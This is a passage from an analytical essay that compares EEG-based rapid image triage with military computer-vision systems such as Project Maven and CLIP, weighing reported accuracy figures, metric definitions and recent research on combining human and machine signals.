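Still, automatic detection can leave people with a lot of work. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency received millions of detections a day. If 1% of a million detections were wrong, people or other software would have to deal with 10,000 mistakes daily. DARPA used EEG to reject false alarms in its 2012 threat-warning system, and that work is still needed. EEG would be worth using for it now only if it handled Maven's false alarms better than a stricter threshold or a second detector, and those false alarms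 are likely to be harder to reject than the ones in 2012.

### Soldiers compared with Maven

In 2024 Bloomberg published the only public figures comparing Maven's accuracy with that of people. According to Nordot's account of them, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, and Maven closer to 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 84% and 60%, and adds that they came from tests and that the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It refers to "objects" instead of tanks, so it isn't clear what range of objects the test covered.

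If both figures measure the share of real tanks identified, the soldiers missed 16 out of 100 and Maven missed 40, or 70 in snow. That is a large gap in the soldiers' favour, five years after deep networks had come to lead most public benchmarks. But an army would not necessarily do better to use soldiers for the whole search, because Maven can process every image, while soldiers miss any tanks in the images they don't open.

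The gap also doesn't show that EEG triage would have beaten Maven. The 84% figure is for people who gave their own answers, probably with more than a tenth of a second for each image. Rapid presentation would have lowered that figure, and an EEG decoder would have lowered it further, as the Army's decoder did in the simulated desert town.

### Why the figures do not form a trend

Maven's accuracy figures of 80% in 2017 and 60% by 2024 describe different tasks, so they don't show that its accuracy rose and then fell.

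| Reported figure | Images and task | Source | What the source leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60%, then about 80% | People, cars and buildings in drone video, December 2017 | Government Executive | Number of false alarms |
| Under half of detections correct | Drone video in Somalia, from late 2017 | Kraus | Share of real objects found |
| 70%, then 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines | *The AI that transformed American warfare* | What counted as a success |
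| 10% to 30% | Ukraine in 2022, before retraining | The Wire China | Score after retraining |
| About 60%, or 30% in snow (soldiers: 84%) | Tanks in several types of imagery, reported in 2024 | Nordot | Viewing time and number of false alarms |

The word "accuracy" may also mean several things here. Suppose a detector meets 100 tanks. It draws a box around 90 of them but labels 30 of those as trucks. It also labels 90 rocks and shadows as tanks. The detector has then

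- found 90% of the tanks as vehicles of some kind
- correctly identified 60% of them
- been right in 40% of the cases in which it reported a tank (60 out of 150).

A programme manager could honestly report any of the three. This is one way the 80% in Government Executive and the error rate of more than half in Kraus could both be true of similar software, even apart from the difference in location.

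The mixture of images matters as much as the definition. If a share s of the test images contains snow, and the detector is right 30% of the time in snow and 70% of the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy is

A = 30s + 70(1 − s)

Assuming A is 70% on images without snow, it falls to 60% when a quarter of the images contain snow and to 40% when three quarters do. The same model could therefore appear to get much worse between an autumn test and a winter one.

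None of the sources gives a test protocol that an outsider could repeat. Manson told The Wire China that the project's team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for how well people did the same work. The 84% figure suggests that the corps later measured human performance, but one percentage for one group of soldiers is a limited baseline for a system that now works on drone video, satellite images and sonar.

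The figures support comparisons within each row. The team's updates improved the software at one site in 2017, the software performed much worse in jungle and snow, and soldiers were better than the software at identifying tanks.

### The agency's claim of human-level detection

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says Maven has helped military commands with objectives that include improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The statement is undated and includes no figures or description of a test.

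The claim can mean that the models have reached human level, or that the agency has improved them with that aim. Even if the agency meant the first, human level depends on which people it had in mind. A model could easily beat a tired analyst in the sixth hour of a drone feed, as the shepherd's case suggests, and still do worse than a fresh analyst with a good satellite image and a few minutes to study it. It could also match people at detecting vehicles but be worse at naming the type. The claim may well be true for some targets, but it is weaker evidence than the Bloomberg figures, which give a number for both models and people.

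Whitworth mainly reported speed when he gave the agency's yearly results in 2025. He told the symposium that latency, the delay before a model returns its detections, had improved by 80% in a year. If that means the delay fell to a fifth of what it had been, the models ran five times faster, but a faster model can still miss just as many tanks. The agency had also accredited two models under a new scheme for checking reliability, which is a step towards proper testing, but Whitworth did not announce any detection rates for them.

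Other public measures have the same limitation. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Smart System could match the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of that saving in labour came from handling data, permissions and weapons in one program.

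The largest target counts come from the 2026 war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the Smart System's help, and 13,000 within a month. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book, Manson reports an official's claim that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. Manson also calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool". Strike counts do not measure how many targets the software missed or how many of its detections were wrong.

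### Ships, small targets and searches in words

The newest public evidence is mixed. In 2023 the US military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale. In the summer of 2025 it showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms could do this "sometimes". She told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data.

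Some of the obstacles are mundane. A drop of spray on the lens can make a drone boat with a single camera lose track of a ship. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that when the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the drones the US was developing for a war in the Pacific, which she attributes partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different aircraft. That failure is weaker evidence of how well detectors work on satellite images, which analysts process on the ground.

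Object size also remains a problem. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth compares the agency's task with a passport gate, where the traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view. An object the agency needs to identify fills about 0.02% of a satellite picture, and its owner is often trying to hide it. In one of the 200-by-200-metre chips that Manor and colleagues showed their viewers, 0.02% would be 8 square metres, about the size of a car.

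The agency is also trying image-language models, which learn from images and text and can look for a category that a user names in words. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that at least three tests of these models were under way and that some showed great promise, but he gave no detection rates. The agency expects generative AI to help analysts discover new types of objects. The main advantage EEG triage still had over the detectors of 2018 was that a viewer could search from a verbal description. If an image-language model can find a new launcher from a description, even with many false alarms, EEG triage loses much of that advantage.

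### A mature technology and manual search

Pierson argues that the main obstacle is now adoption. In Pierson's view, computer vision is mature for detecting changes across wide areas and tracking objects such as vehicles, ships and launchers over time. Yet US intelligence and defence organisations "continue to rely predominantly on human-centric workflows", in which analysts scan images, identify objects and assess changes by hand.

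This can be true even though Maven has gained many users. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the Smart System had roughly 80,000 a year later. A person with access to Maven may still search most images by eye, and an agency can use detectors to find targets while its analysts write their other reports the old way. Pierson complains that successful programmes have struggled to spread beyond their original purpose.

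The reasons Pierson gives are mostly institutional. Secrecy rules keep training images away from developers, who therefore can't update models as opponents change their equipment. Approval procedures prevent changes to a model after purchase. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgements and have little guidance on how far they may rely on a model's confidence score. Many also worry about what their work will be worth if images go through automated detection first. Pierson would make automated detection the default for the first search.

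The argument is persuasive about the scale of the problem, but less persuasive in treating it as almost entirely institutional. Pierson writes that analysts treat automation as advisory even when models outperform people, but gives no detection rates. In Manson's account of Ukraine, a model that had worked elsewhere failed to recognise tanks in the snow, which is a good reason for analysts to be cautious. A rule that keeps recent images from developers is an institutional problem, but it also makes the detector less accurate.

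Pierson also cautions that while general analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank or a truck, someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. These two Russian tank models look much alike from above, but the difference can have legal consequences or affect the risk of escalation. To tell them apart, detectors need high-quality labelled images, which are hard to obtain and go out of date as opponents modify or disguise their vehicles.

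This caveat does little to strengthen the case for EEG triage. A first sort only requires finding the tank, and Pierson considers software ready for that. Telling the two tank models apart requires a careful look at a sharp image, which rapid presentation does not allow.

If institutional habits could slow the adoption of software that runs on ordinary computers, as Pierson describes, they could also have held back EEG, which requires electrodes, calibration and rest breaks, however well it worked. EEG's absence from service is therefore poor evidence about its accuracy. It is better evidence about the burden of using EEG, because Maven met many of the same habits and spread anyway, even while its detectors were still making serious mistakes.

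## EEG triage research beside newer vision models, 2020 to 2026

Maven spread through the US military without EEG, but university researchers kept working on EEG triage, and many of the recent papers come from China. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Paradigm in Brain-Computer Interface*, analysed 86 papers from 2015 to 2024. (A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into input for a computer.) At fewer than nine papers a year, the field is tiny compared with computer vision. China's national science foundation helped fund another survey, *A Review of Research Progress on Brain-Computer Interface Systems* (2024).

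Xu and colleagues found few studies that tested different kinds of target with different groups of viewers, or that combined EEG with other signals. They recommend including viewers of all ages, designing displays that are easier to use, and improving the algorithms. These changes would make EEG triage more practical but wouldn't show whether it finds anything that a current vision model misses.

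### The case for EEG after deep learning

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepted that computer vision had become a major method for recognising images, but objected that it needs a lot of images, training time and computing power, and still generalises poorly. They wrote that people recognise objects at a glance, cope with changes in scale, lighting and background, and can detect a target in under 150 milliseconds.

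*Influence of Video Dynamics on EEG-based Single-Trial Video Target Surveillance System* (2023) argues that armies have few pictures of hostile targets to train a detector on. *Dual Brain EEG Decoding for Target Detection via Joint Learning* says that computer vision alone often struggles with camouflage.

A shortage of training pictures is a real problem for an ordinary detector. But EEG triage relies on a decoder as well as a human viewer, and the decoder has some of the same weaknesses as the detector. Zheng and colleagues recorded 14 people on two days about 23 days apart, because brain signals change over time and a decoder trained on one day may do badly on another. To train the decoder, they first showed each person 1,400 street scenes, 56 of which contained people. The advantage of EEG triage is that the training pictures need not show the eventual target, as long as the decoder still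 works when the target changes.

Zheng and colleagues had people watch in pairs and combined their brain signals, which gave significantly better results than one viewer's signals. *Group-member selection for RSVP-based collaborative brain-computer interfaces* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same recordings to choose whom to pair, and the chosen pairs did better than random ones. Combining two responses to a picture reduces the noise but doubles the human time spent on it. Si and colleagues acknowledge the labour and equipment required. For an agency with too few analysts, these demands would cancel much of the benefit of a fast first sort.

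### Vehicles at night

Cui and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons from this period. Nine people viewed 1,500 night driving scenes at five per second, and a quarter of the scenes contained a target vehicle. YOLOv3 processed the same scenes, and a program then combined its scores with those from the EEG.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
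| EEG | 72.2% | 20.4% | 75.9% | 0.818 |
| YOLOv3 | 66.5% | 13.1% | 76.7% | 0.867 |
| Both | 81.0% | 12.0% | 84.5% | 0.912 |

EEG found more of the vehicles than the detector but raised more false alarms. Lowering the detector's threshold would also make it find more vehicles and raise more false alarms, so the higher hit rate doesn't make EEG the better method. The detector had the higher AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

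The thresholds seem to have affected the results considerably. In the test with the ninth viewer, the detector had an AUC of 0.859 but a balanced accuracy of only 63%, which suggests a badly chosen threshold. That viewer also had the best EEG result by balanced accuracy. Without the ninth viewer, the averages are 78% for the detector and 74% for EEG, so the near tie in the table depends heavily on that one test.

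Cui and colleagues combined the two scores with a rule that leaves room for doubt. Suppose a source gives a picture a probability p of containing a vehicle. The rule multiplies p by the source's hit rate to get its support for "target", T. It multiplies 1 − p by the share of non-targets that the source correctly rejects to get its support for "non-target", N. Whatever remains of the total of 1 is undecided, U. The combined support for a target is then

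T = (T₁T₂ + T₁U₂ + U₁T₂) / (1 − K)

where K = T₁N₂ + N₁T₂ measures how far the two sources contradict each other.

For example, the EEG decoder might give a dark picture a probability of 0.9 while the detector gives it 0.4. With the average rates in the table, the EEG contributes 0.65 for a target, 0.08 against, and 0.27 undecided. The detector contributes 0.27 for, 0.52 against, and 0.21 undecided. The combined result is 0.60 for a target, 0.31 against, and 0.09 undecided, so the strong brain response outweighs the detector's low score.

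Combining EEG with the detector gave a higher AUC than the detector alone for seven of the nine viewers and a slightly lower one for the other two. For one of those two, EEG alone had an AUC of only 0.747, compared with the detector's 0.916, and apparently added more noise than information. EEG alone beat the detector for two viewers.

So the EEG contained information about these scenes that this detector missed, but a good detector might have missed much less. YOLOv3 came out in 2018, four years before the study. Cui and colleagues trained it on 2,000 images, half of them taken in daylight, whereas the developers of one collision-avoidance system trained the same model on about 200,000. Vehicles are also a poor example of a target with few labelled pictures. But the high share of targets may have made EEG perform worse too, because the P300 depends on targets being rare.

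### How CLIP searches for a named target

The argument for EEG is stronger when nobody has labelled pictures of the target. Li and colleagues tested that situation with CLIP as the comparison, which is much more relevant than YOLOv3. CLIP is an image-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, and it lets a user name a target in words instead of supplying labelled examples.

CLIP contains two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length, 512 numbers in the version that Li and colleagues used. During training, the networks receive batches of pictures with their captions. Gradient descent adjusts both networks so that each picture's list points in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption, and in a different direction from the lists for the other captions. The usual measure of agreement between a picture's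 list I and a text's list T is the cosine similarity:

sim(I, T) = (I · T) / (|I| |T|)

It is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

If each list had only two numbers, a satellite picture might become (0.6, 0.8), the word "plane" (0.8, 0.6), and the phrase "nontarget background" (1, 0). The picture's similarity is 0.96 to "plane" and 0.60 to the background phrase, so CLIP would match it with "plane". To look for harbours instead, the user types "harbour". Nobody has to label harbours first, because CLIP has already learned from captions to connect the word with pictures of harbours. For the same reason, CLIP will probably do poorly on an object that rarely appeared in the captions.

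Li and colleagues added a step to make CLIP's output more useful to an EEG decoder. After comparing the picture with the two phrases, their program takes CLIP's list of numbers for the word "target" or "nontarget", depending on which phrase matched better. It adds this list to the part of the model that summarises the whole image, then runs the picture through CLIP's layers again. The resulting features depend less on the kind of object and more on whether it is the one the user wants, which is the kind of information a P300 carries.

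Naming the target in words made a large difference. When Li and colleagues added CLIP's ordinary image features to the EEG, the results got worse in every test. With training on people and testing on planes, balanced accuracy fell from 81.9% for EEG alone to 62.4%, because learning which image features go with people teaches a model little about planes. When the target was named in words, the combination of EEG and images reached 89.4% on the same test.

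### Six tests on a new target

Li and colleagues divided 71 viewers among three searches. Twenty looked for planes in satellite images, 20 for cars in drone photographs, and 31 for people in street scenes. All of them saw ten images a second, about 4% of which contained targets.

For each test, the team trained the EEG decoder on recordings from all the viewers in one search and tested it on recordings from all the viewers in another. Nobody took part in more than one search, so the target, scenery and viewers were all new to the decoder. The decoder was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It split each one-second recording into 50 slices and learned how they relate to each other.

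| Trained on | Tested on | EEG alone | Image and text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Planes | 84.8% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| People | Planes | 81.9% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Planes | Cars | 84.2% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| People | Cars | 79.2% | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| Planes | People | 77.2% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Cars | People | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

The figures are average balanced accuracies. Image and text alone scored higher than EEG alone in five of the six tests, though by only 0.2 points when training on people and testing on cars. EEG alone scored nearly four points higher when training on planes and testing on cars. Combining EEG with image and text gave the highest accuracy in all six tests. The improvement over image and text alone was statistically significant in every test except training on cars and testing on people, where it was 1.2 points.

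Li and colleagues tried 11 other EEG decoders, and none beat image and text alone in any of the five tests that EEG had lost. One of these decoders was the two-stage decoder that Gerson and colleagues had used in 2006. The best of the newer decoders scored only about 2.5 to 5 points higher than it in each test.

EEG did best when the decoder was trained on planes and tested on cars, or the reverse. Li and colleagues found that the average brain responses to these two targets, measured at the back of the head, differed significantly at 22% of moments, compared with 45% for people and planes. This fits the decoder's results but qualifies the claim that a viewer responds the same way to every target. A decoder trained on one kind of target seems to work better on some new targets than on others, and a user may not know in advance which ones.

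The EEG scores also varied more across viewers than the image and text score, which hardly changed because it didn't depend on who was watching. When the system was trained on people and tested on cars, the EEG scores had a standard deviation of about eight points. Combining EEG with image and text reduced this to about four points. Training on two searches instead of one raised the combined scores further, to 90.4% for planes, 88.8% for cars and 85.2% for people.

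As a rough estimate, suppose 10,000 images contain 400 targets and each method's hit rate equals the share of non-targets it correctly rejects. When a system trained on cars looks for planes, adding EEG to image and text would find about nine more planes and remove about 210 of some 1,260 false alarms. At one second per false alarm, that saves three and a half minutes of checking, but an analyst would have to spend about 50 minutes viewing the images. When a system trained on people looks for cars, EEG would find about 26 more targets and save about ten minutes of checking. The extra targets could justify the effort if missing one is serious enough, but the system would be slower than CLIP alone.

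### The argument from new targets

The best remaining argument for EEG triage was that a viewer could search from a verbal description. In Li and colleagues' tests, an image-language model also worked from the name of the target, and usually did better than EEG. Users who lack labelled pictures therefore now have an alternative to EEG triage and searching by hand. EEG could still improve the result, but its supporters had claimed a larger role for it.

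Planes, cars and people were new to the EEG decoder but not to CLIP, because all three are common in captioned photographs. A launcher first paraded next year will have few captions or none. An analyst could still describe it to either CLIP or a human viewer as a long truck with tubes on its back. Li and colleagues did not test a target like this, so their results weaken the argument for familiar objects but do not settle it for unfamiliar ones.

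Li and colleagues could also have tested a much stronger vision model. They used the smallest transformer version of CLIP that OpenAI released, which was by then about four years old. It takes pictures 224 pixels wide and divides them into squares 32 pixels wide. If a drone photograph is 1,920 pixels wide, a car 100 pixels long shrinks to about 12 pixels, well under half the width of a square. This may be one reason CLIP did worse on cars than on planes, though Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. A larger model, or one trained on overhead images, would probably have beaten EEG by more.

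Li and colleagues didn't test a specialised detector either. Their plane images came from DIOR, a large labelled collection of satellite images. Testing a detector trained on other DIOR images would have shown how well software does when labels are available. These results don't show how much EEG would add to such a detector or to a newer image-language model. A better model leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and the gain from adding EEG depends on whether viewers see the targets the model still misses.

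The team's other dataset, described in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, comes from 43 people who looked for pairs of similar targets in satellite images, such as harbours and parking lots. Brain responses to two kinds of target are so alike that, according to the paper, existing decoders do not separate them well enough for practical use. The team added an eye tracker to help distinguish them. Object detectors routinely label each object they find, though the label may be wrong.

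### Faint and hidden targets

Some researchers have studied targets that are hard to see, on which software might be expected to fail. In *EEG-Based Target Detection Using an RSVP Paradigm*, Lian, Qiao and colleagues (2023) showed 18 people the digits 0 to 9, five a second, and asked them to look for one digit. The digits ranged from white to very dark grey, in five steps, on a black screen. The ethics committee of China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences approved the experiment. The team suggests the method could be used to detect vehicles and people in concealed surroundings.

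Viewers' P300 brain response was significantly weaker and later only at the dimmest level, where it fell from 8.9 to 7.8 microvolts and peaked about 60 milliseconds later than for white digits. At that level the decoder's accuracy was 75% with 62 electrodes and 73% with the best six, which is useful because a cap with fewer electrodes is easier to wear. These figures are harder to interpret because only one digit in ten was the target. If they are plain accuracy, a program that never reported a target would score higher, at 90%.

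The dim digits are also a poor stand-in for hidden vehicles. They were hard for people to see, but every background pixel had a value of zero, so a simple program could find even the dimmest digit by looking for any pixel above zero. A camouflage net, by contrast, makes an object resemble its surroundings. The experiment compared brightness levels and sets of electrodes, and doesn't show an advantage over even very simple software.

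Well-hidden targets may also take longer to spot than RSVP allows. Lian and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that showed satellite images of dim airplanes too slowly to count as rapid presentation. *RSVP-based BCI for inconspicuous targets* (2024) describes a test with targets that varied in size, location and concealment. The researchers also wanted a way to screen out "BCI-blind" people, for whom brain-computer interfaces do not work. An agency that relied on EEG triage might have to choose its analysts partly by how readable their brain signals were.

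Outside China, Kim's doctoral thesis at the Korean university KAIST, *EEG decoding for detection in rapid serial visual presentation* (2024), proposed a system for detecting small targets that combines EEG, computer vision and the viewer's own response. The design is sensible, but the viewer's response could account for most of the human contribution. In the US Army's fusion experiment, EEG added almost nothing once the team had the viewers' button presses. A fair test of Kim's design would include a version with only the vision model and the viewer's response.

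Meanwhile, computer-vision researchers have been building detectors specifically for camouflaged objects. *HVPNet* (2026) describes several that borrow ideas from human vision. One takes a series of glimpses and refines its estimate of the object's location, much as a person searches a scene. Another represents its uncertainty about which parts of the picture belong to the object. HVPNet itself is a small network for finding both conspicuous and camouflaged objects.

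*Align and Surpass Human Camouflaged Perception* (2025) uses rewards (reinforcement learning) to train a model that handles both images and text. The model learns to switch between the whole picture and smaller parts of it while it reasons about what might be hidden there. A person can do this too, but not at the speed of RSVP. The paper also notes that camouflage is a challenge for human vision. Animals evolved it to hide from predators, and armies design much of theirs to fool people.

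These detectors are a much better baseline than a general detector trained on clear pictures, but they don't settle the question for military images because many of the objects in this research are animals photographed at fairly close range. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) has people and machines work together on this task. The task is well suited to testing what a viewer can add, which the experiment with dim digits can't show.

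### Low-quality video

*Low-Quality Video Target Detection Based on EEG Signal Using Eye Movement Alignment* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used a task more like a military search. Eight people watched 240 clips of simulated drone footage of the sea, each 20 seconds long. Half contained an aircraft or a carrier, partly hidden by clouds, waves or islands. The video played continuously instead of flashing past as separate images.

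Continuous video makes the EEG harder to decode. With RSVP, the computer can look for a P300 shortly after each picture appears. In a video, the viewer may take several seconds to notice a ship behind a cloud, so the time when the ship appears doesn't show which part of the recording to examine.

Shi and colleagues used an eye tracker to estimate when viewers found a moving target. People's eyes jump from place to place while they search, then follow the target smoothly once they find it. The program compared the viewer's gaze with the target's known position and marked the moment when the gaze landed on the target and moved at less than 30 degrees a second. It then trained the decoder on the next second of EEG. Accuracy rose to 84.6%, from 74.6% when the team used the moment the target appeared.

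The program requires the target's location, so it can help train the decoder but can't be used this way in a real search. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran a simulated live test on recorded EEG, in which the decoder processed a one-second stretch of signal every tenth of a second. They could require several positive results in a row before the system reported a target.

| Positive results required in a row | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
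|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 23% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 7% |

The hit rates are high for partly hidden targets, but a patrol drone may film empty sea for hours. At ten decisions a second, the decoder would make 36,000 an hour, so even a small error rate would cause frequent false alarms. Unlike EEG triage with still images, the method also doesn't save viewing time, because a person has to watch the video at normal speed. Participants reported after each clip whether they had seen a target, and an operator could also report targets by pressing a button.

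Shi and colleagues say that EEG has advantages over detection by machines or by hand, but they leave a comparison with both to future work. They offer thin evidence that low-quality targets remain a challenge for machine vision. They first cite a 2005 paper on why people's response times vary, and later a 2020 article about machine learning with small or noisy datasets. Neither can show how well a current detector would perform on their videos.

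Later work from the Beijing Institute of Technology, where Shi and colleagues are based, went in two directions, one of which was better EEG decoding. *Brain-inspired deep learning model for EEG-based low-quality video target detection* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a decoder that processes the early part of the response, when the viewer recognises the target, separately from the later part, when the viewer follows it. It outperformed the decoders it was compared with and still performed well when participants were distracted. These results don't help a user choose between EEG and a vision model.

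In *Brain-computer Collaborative Method for Low Quality Video Object Detection*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined EEG with computer vision. They report that this substantially reduced false alarms, which raised accuracy and the F1 score. As with DARPA's threat-warning system, the value of that reduction depends on how many false alarms a good vision model would have raised on its own.

The case for EEG is weaker when the footage is clear. In the experiment behind *SAST-GCN*, a 2022 paper on decoding viewers' EEG responses to video, 34 students looked for vehicles in 200 drone clips filmed along a wide street. After each clip, they pressed a key to report whether they had seen one. This is a reasonable way to study brain responses to video, but object detectors have had the most training on vehicles in open streets.

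### EEG as a guide for a vision model

*BrainFocus* (September 2026) gives EEG a much smaller role. A decoder uses the EEG to predict what kind of object the person is looking at. If the prediction's confidence score passes a threshold, a YOLO detector looks for that kind of object in the image and draws a box around it. If the box's confidence score passes a second threshold, the program crops the image to the box and sends the crop to an image-language model with a question. If either score is too low, the model gets the whole image.

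The EEG here only suggests which part of the image the vision model should process, so that it can skip the rest. The fallback limits the harm from a wrong guess, and it works only because the model can usually answer the question without EEG. A person who already knows which part of an image matters could also draw a box around it with a mouse.

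## What a human observer still adds

A person can be useful in a search even if recording their brain signals is not. Arguments about EEG triage tend to merge three claims: that EEG is obsolete for getting a viewer's answer, that human vision is obsolete for finding targets, and that human judgement is obsolete for deciding what to do about them.

In the US Army's fusion experiment, viewers' button presses improved on the software's results, and EEG added almost nothing further. This is evidence against using EEG, but it doesn't show that human viewers are unnecessary. A fair test of human vision compares software with people who have enough time to look. In the one public comparison with Maven, soldiers identified 84% of tanks and the software identified about 60%.

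Detection rates don't show whether human judgement is obsolete. Maven's detection of a vehicle near al-Baghdadi's compound was probably correct, but the decision to fire depended on who was inside.

### When a weaker observer helps

EEG has mostly scored below software in recent tests, but a weaker observer can still improve a stronger one. Suppose a detector and an EEG decoder each score every chip. Scale both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1, and let targets score d₁ higher than other chips on one scale and d₂ higher on the other. Assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the two sources err independently. The best combination then weights each score x by its own d:

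s = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂

On this combined scale, targets score d₁² + d₂² higher on average, and the standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives a combined separation of √(d₁² + d₂²). As in the earlier model of EEG noise, the AUC is Φ(d/√2). If z is the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUC, then

z² = z₁² + z₂²

In the night-time vehicle study by Cui and colleagues, EEG had an AUC of 0.818 (z = 0.908) and YOLOv3 had an AUC of 0.867 (z = 1.112). The formula gives a combined z of 1.436, or an AUC of 0.924, compared with the combined AUC of 0.912 that the study found.

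Under these assumptions, any observer better than guessing helps if the program weights the observer's signal correctly. If the detector had an AUC of 0.99, adding the same EEG with the best weights would raise it to 0.994. With equal weights, the combined AUC would be 0.989, slightly worse than the detector alone.

The table applies the formula to a set of 10,000 chips with 100 targets. It gives the average number of empty chips that rank above a target, which is roughly how many an analyst would open before reaching it. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.2 between the EEG's errors and the detector's.

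| Detector's AUC | Detector alone | With EEG, independent errors | With EEG, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.867 | 1,317 | 748 | 935 |
| 0.95 | 495 | 298 | 399 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 62 | 88 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

If EEG and the detector make independent errors, adding EEG removes more than a third of the remaining ranking errors even when the detector is excellent. But the absolute saving shrinks as the detector improves. At one second per chip, EEG would save the analyst about nine and a half minutes with the weakest detector and 37 seconds with a detector at 0.99, and in both cases someone would first have to watch all 10,000 chips.

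### Testing the independence assumption

If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of only 0.13 would explain the difference between the predicted 0.924 and the measured 0.912. The difference could also arise because the scores don't follow bell curves or because the combination rule wasn't the best one, and it is small compared with the variation between viewers. Still, some correlation is likely. Cui and colleagues chose night scenes because a lack of visual information can weaken or remove the brain response, and a vehicle too dark for the viewer may also be too dark for the detector.

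The CLIP experiment by Li, Wei and colleagues is a harsher test. The same rule works for balanced accuracy if a method's hit rate equals the share of non-targets it correctly rejects. When the system trained on cars and searched for planes, independent errors would have given a combined balanced accuracy of 93.6%, but the system reached 89.1%. It fell short of the prediction in all six tests, by about 2 to 4.5 points. Correlated errors may be part of the reason. The system had also learned to weight its sources on a different target, so those weights may have been wrong for the new one.

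Correlation matters more as detectors improve, because the weaker source adds nothing once ρ reaches the ratio of its z to the stronger source's z. For the EEG in the night-time study, that ratio falls from 0.82 with YOLOv3 to 0.39 with a detector at 0.99. The targets that an excellent detector still misses are probably tiny, blurred or hidden, so a viewer would also struggle to see them in a tenth of a second.

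Engineers can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it is zero. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model of when combining human and machine image classifiers helps. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes a method of this kind that learns the correlation and the accuracy of both the person and the machine from labelled cases.

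### People and networks on distorted images

How much a person adds to a network depends partly on whether the two misidentify the same images. Researchers have tested this by comparing how people and networks classify distorted photographs of everyday objects.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on twelve kinds of image distortion, and people coped better with nearly all of them. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on the others. Maven's failures in jungle and snow fit this pattern.

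Three years later, the best networks had mostly caught up. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Models did better on 12 sets, but people did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images of objects given the texture of something else. The largest improvements came from training on more images, nearly a billion in one case.

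The people in that experiment saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that limited further processing. The team did this to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and acknowledged that people might do better with more time. EEG triage shows chips just as briefly. By 2021, the best models could therefore match or beat people at naming everyday objects under roughly the viewing conditions of EEG triage, though an analyst with time to study an image would be harder to match.

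Models trained on web images had probably already seen plenty of blur and noise, which was one reason to doubt the 2021 result. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions for *LAION-C* that rarely appear online, such as breaking a photograph into bent vertical strips or covering it with stickers. Nineteen students had 2.5 seconds per image. The best model clearly beat the best student on three distortions and roughly tied on the other three, but people beat every model on the most severe version of the strips.

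This weakens the claim that people are better at handling the unfamiliar, even when they get more than a glance. However, the students were not trained analysts, and the photographs were taken from the ground and showed things like birds, chairs and dogs. Li, Klein and colleagues also suspect that the models used the background to identify some of the objects. In military images, relying on the background could fail as soon as it changes.

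After the team retrained one large model on images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on the strips and from 25% to 67% on the stickers. The distorted images already contained enough information, but the model needed labelled examples to use it.

People seem to keep an advantage on heavily blurred images, which matters for satellite imagery. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked distortions by how far they lowered human accuracy, and found that people often beat the models when blur was strong. The researchers reanalysed human data from the 2021 study, which had four people for each level of distortion, so this isn't independent confirmation.

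These researchers also compared which images people and models got wrong. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

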